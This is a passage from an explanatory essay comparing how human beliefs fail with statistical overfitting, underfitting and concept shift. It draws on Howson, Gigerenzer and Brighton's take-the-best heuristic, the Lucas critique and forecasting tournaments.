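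The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1990 that fitting a theory to the facts was "probably not such a bad thing after all". In one of his examples, an urn holds an unknown share of black tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. This refutes the view that only successful predictions can support a theory. But estimating one proportion from 1,000 draws carries little risk of overfitting, as the standard error is only 1.4 percentage points. Hitchcock and Sober can accept the example, since their argument matters most when nobody knows how many theories the author tried before finding one that fitted.

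That is also why it matters whether scientists are honest about having seen the data before making their predictions. *State of the field* (2013), a review of this debate, describes a scientist who already has the data but pretends to have predicted them, and quotes a philosopher who compares this to fabricating results. In statistical terms, the scientist is reporting a training error as a held-out error.

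### Four ways for a belief to go wrong

Everyday beliefs can fail for any of the four causes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Belief | Likely cause of failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour is behind a lost parcel, a burst pipe and a dead hedge | Overfitting | See whether the theory predicts the next mishap |
| "You get what you pay for" | Underfitting | Apply it to purchases you already remember |
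| Phone relatives abroad only in the evening, when calls are cheaper | Concept shift | Look up today's prices |
| "I would stay calm in a fire", from someone who has never faced an emergency | No fitting | Ask what experience the belief came from |

Three different mishaps would have led to a different theory, perhaps one that blamed someone other than the neighbour. This sensitivity to the particular data is typical of overfitting. In *Excess Capacity Learning*, Dubova and Sloman (2023) give conspiracy theories as an extreme example of people's tendency to build convoluted explanations for every data point. But they warn against assuming that complicated thinking always predicts badly. People often remember individual cases and also learn the general pattern. Some overparametrised models similarly fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well (benign interpolation).

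The evidence on whether people prefer simple explanations is mixed too. In experiments that Dubova and Sloman review, adults and preschoolers preferred simpler causal explanations of simple events. In more realistic situations, adults preferred explanations with several causes, even when one cause was enough. One proposal to reconcile these findings is that people look for explanations about as complex as they expect the subject to be.

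The slogan about prices fails on cases that people who believe it already know, such as cheap salt being as good as expensive salt. These exceptions follow a pattern, because price is a poor guide to quality when the products are nearly identical. If the exceptions had no pattern, the slogan might be the best rule available. The rule about phone calls was correct when people learned it, so thinking harder about old phone bills won't improve it. The belief about the fire may be true, but people's confidence in it doesn't come from evidence about fires.

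A belief can also move from one category to another. The theory about the neighbour began by fitting a few coincidences too closely. If the believer then takes the neighbour's friendliness as a cover, no new observation can count against the theory, and new evidence stops shaping it.

### When simple heuristics predict better

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that people often predict well because they ignore information. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, you check clues such as whether each is a capital or has a top football team, starting with the most reliable. You decide by the first clue that differs between the two and ignore the rest.

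Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of two methods across 20 problems, from house prices to school dropout rates. Multiple regression weighs all the clues together, while take-the-best ignores most of them. Regression fitted the known cases better, getting 77% of pairs right to take-the-best's 75%, but on new cases take-the-best got 71% right to regression's 68%. They explain this with the bias-variance decomposition. Ignoring most clues adds bias, but when samples are small, the reduction in variance can outweigh it.

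Another example comes from shops that need to know which customers have stopped buying. Some managers assume that anyone who hasn't bought anything for a certain number of months has stopped. For a clothing retailer, this rule classified 83% of customers correctly, and a standard statistical model 75%. For an online music shop, both classified 77% correctly.

These results don't show that less information is better in general. As with Dawes's equal weights, someone has to know which clues matter. The regression in the 20 problems also had no penalty on large weights. In 2018, Paula Parpart and colleagues showed that heuristics such as take-the-best behave like models with an extremely strong prior preference about the weights. Models with a moderate preference, which still used all the clues, usually predicted best. A simple heuristic is a good choice when data are scarce or time is short,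 but a well-regularised model can often do better.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models to predict the effects of new policies. The patterns in economic data depend on how people make decisions, and people decide differently when policy changes. So a pattern that held for decades can break down because a government tries to exploit it.

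The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose inflation has varied unpredictably between 0% and 4%, so people have come to expect 2%. When prices rise faster than expected, firms hire more workers, and unemployment follows the rule

> unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In the data, years with 4% inflation have 5% unemployment. A government that sees this may decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Unemployment falls to 5% at first, but once people come to expect this rate, actual inflation no longer exceeds expected inflation. Unemployment then returns to 6%, and inflation stays higher than it was before.

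The original model need not have been overfitted, and its data included 4% inflation. The policy caused concept shift, because the same rate of inflation now goes with a different rate of unemployment. Including expected inflation in the model would have turned this into a shift in the inputs alone, just as recording the variety did for the mangoes. Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions behind the patterns, so that they could work out how people would respond to a new policy. Such a model can still fail if its assumptions about how people decide are wrong.

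### Where the analogy fails

Unlike the mango buyer, who has a list of fifty mangoes, people seldom have a list of the cases behind a belief. They remember striking events better than dull ones, and they may count a story heard from three friends as three cases. This leaves it unclear how well the belief fits the cases behind it (its training error) and how easily it could have fit them by luck.

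It is also unclear which new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Someone who forms a view of marriage from their parents and friends may find that it fails for strangers. This could be overfitting to a few couples or a shift to a different population, depending on how broadly we define the source. The same ambiguity arose with the wildlife cameras, but the researchers could at least say how they had chosen their sites.

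Beliefs also don't come with an agreed loss function. Someone may mean "You get what you pay for" as a warning against false economies, and then a few pounds wasted on salt hardly matter. People also hold beliefs for comfort or because their friends share them, and a belief can serve those purposes even if it predicts badly.

Held-out cases are perhaps the hardest to find. By the time people ask whether an opinion was right, they have often adjusted it to fit what happened, or they remember it as more accurate than it was. This is easy to do with a vague opinion such as "there will be trouble", which fits almost any outcome.

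The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply directly to human reasoning either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that they apply to formal rules that fix a conclusion for every possible set of data, and clearly not to reasoning with irreducibly informal elements, which may include everyday and even scientific reasoning. Data alone don't determine a conclusion for people either, but nobody can calculate a person's average error over all possible worlds without knowing what the person would conclude in each.

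Forecasting tournaments test people's beliefs on new cases. Participants write down a probability for a clearly defined event before a deadline, and the organisers score it afterwards, often by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event gets a penalty of 0.81 if it doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. After a few hundred forecasts, a person's average penalty shows how well they predicted new cases, and they can't improve it by changing their mind about those cases later.
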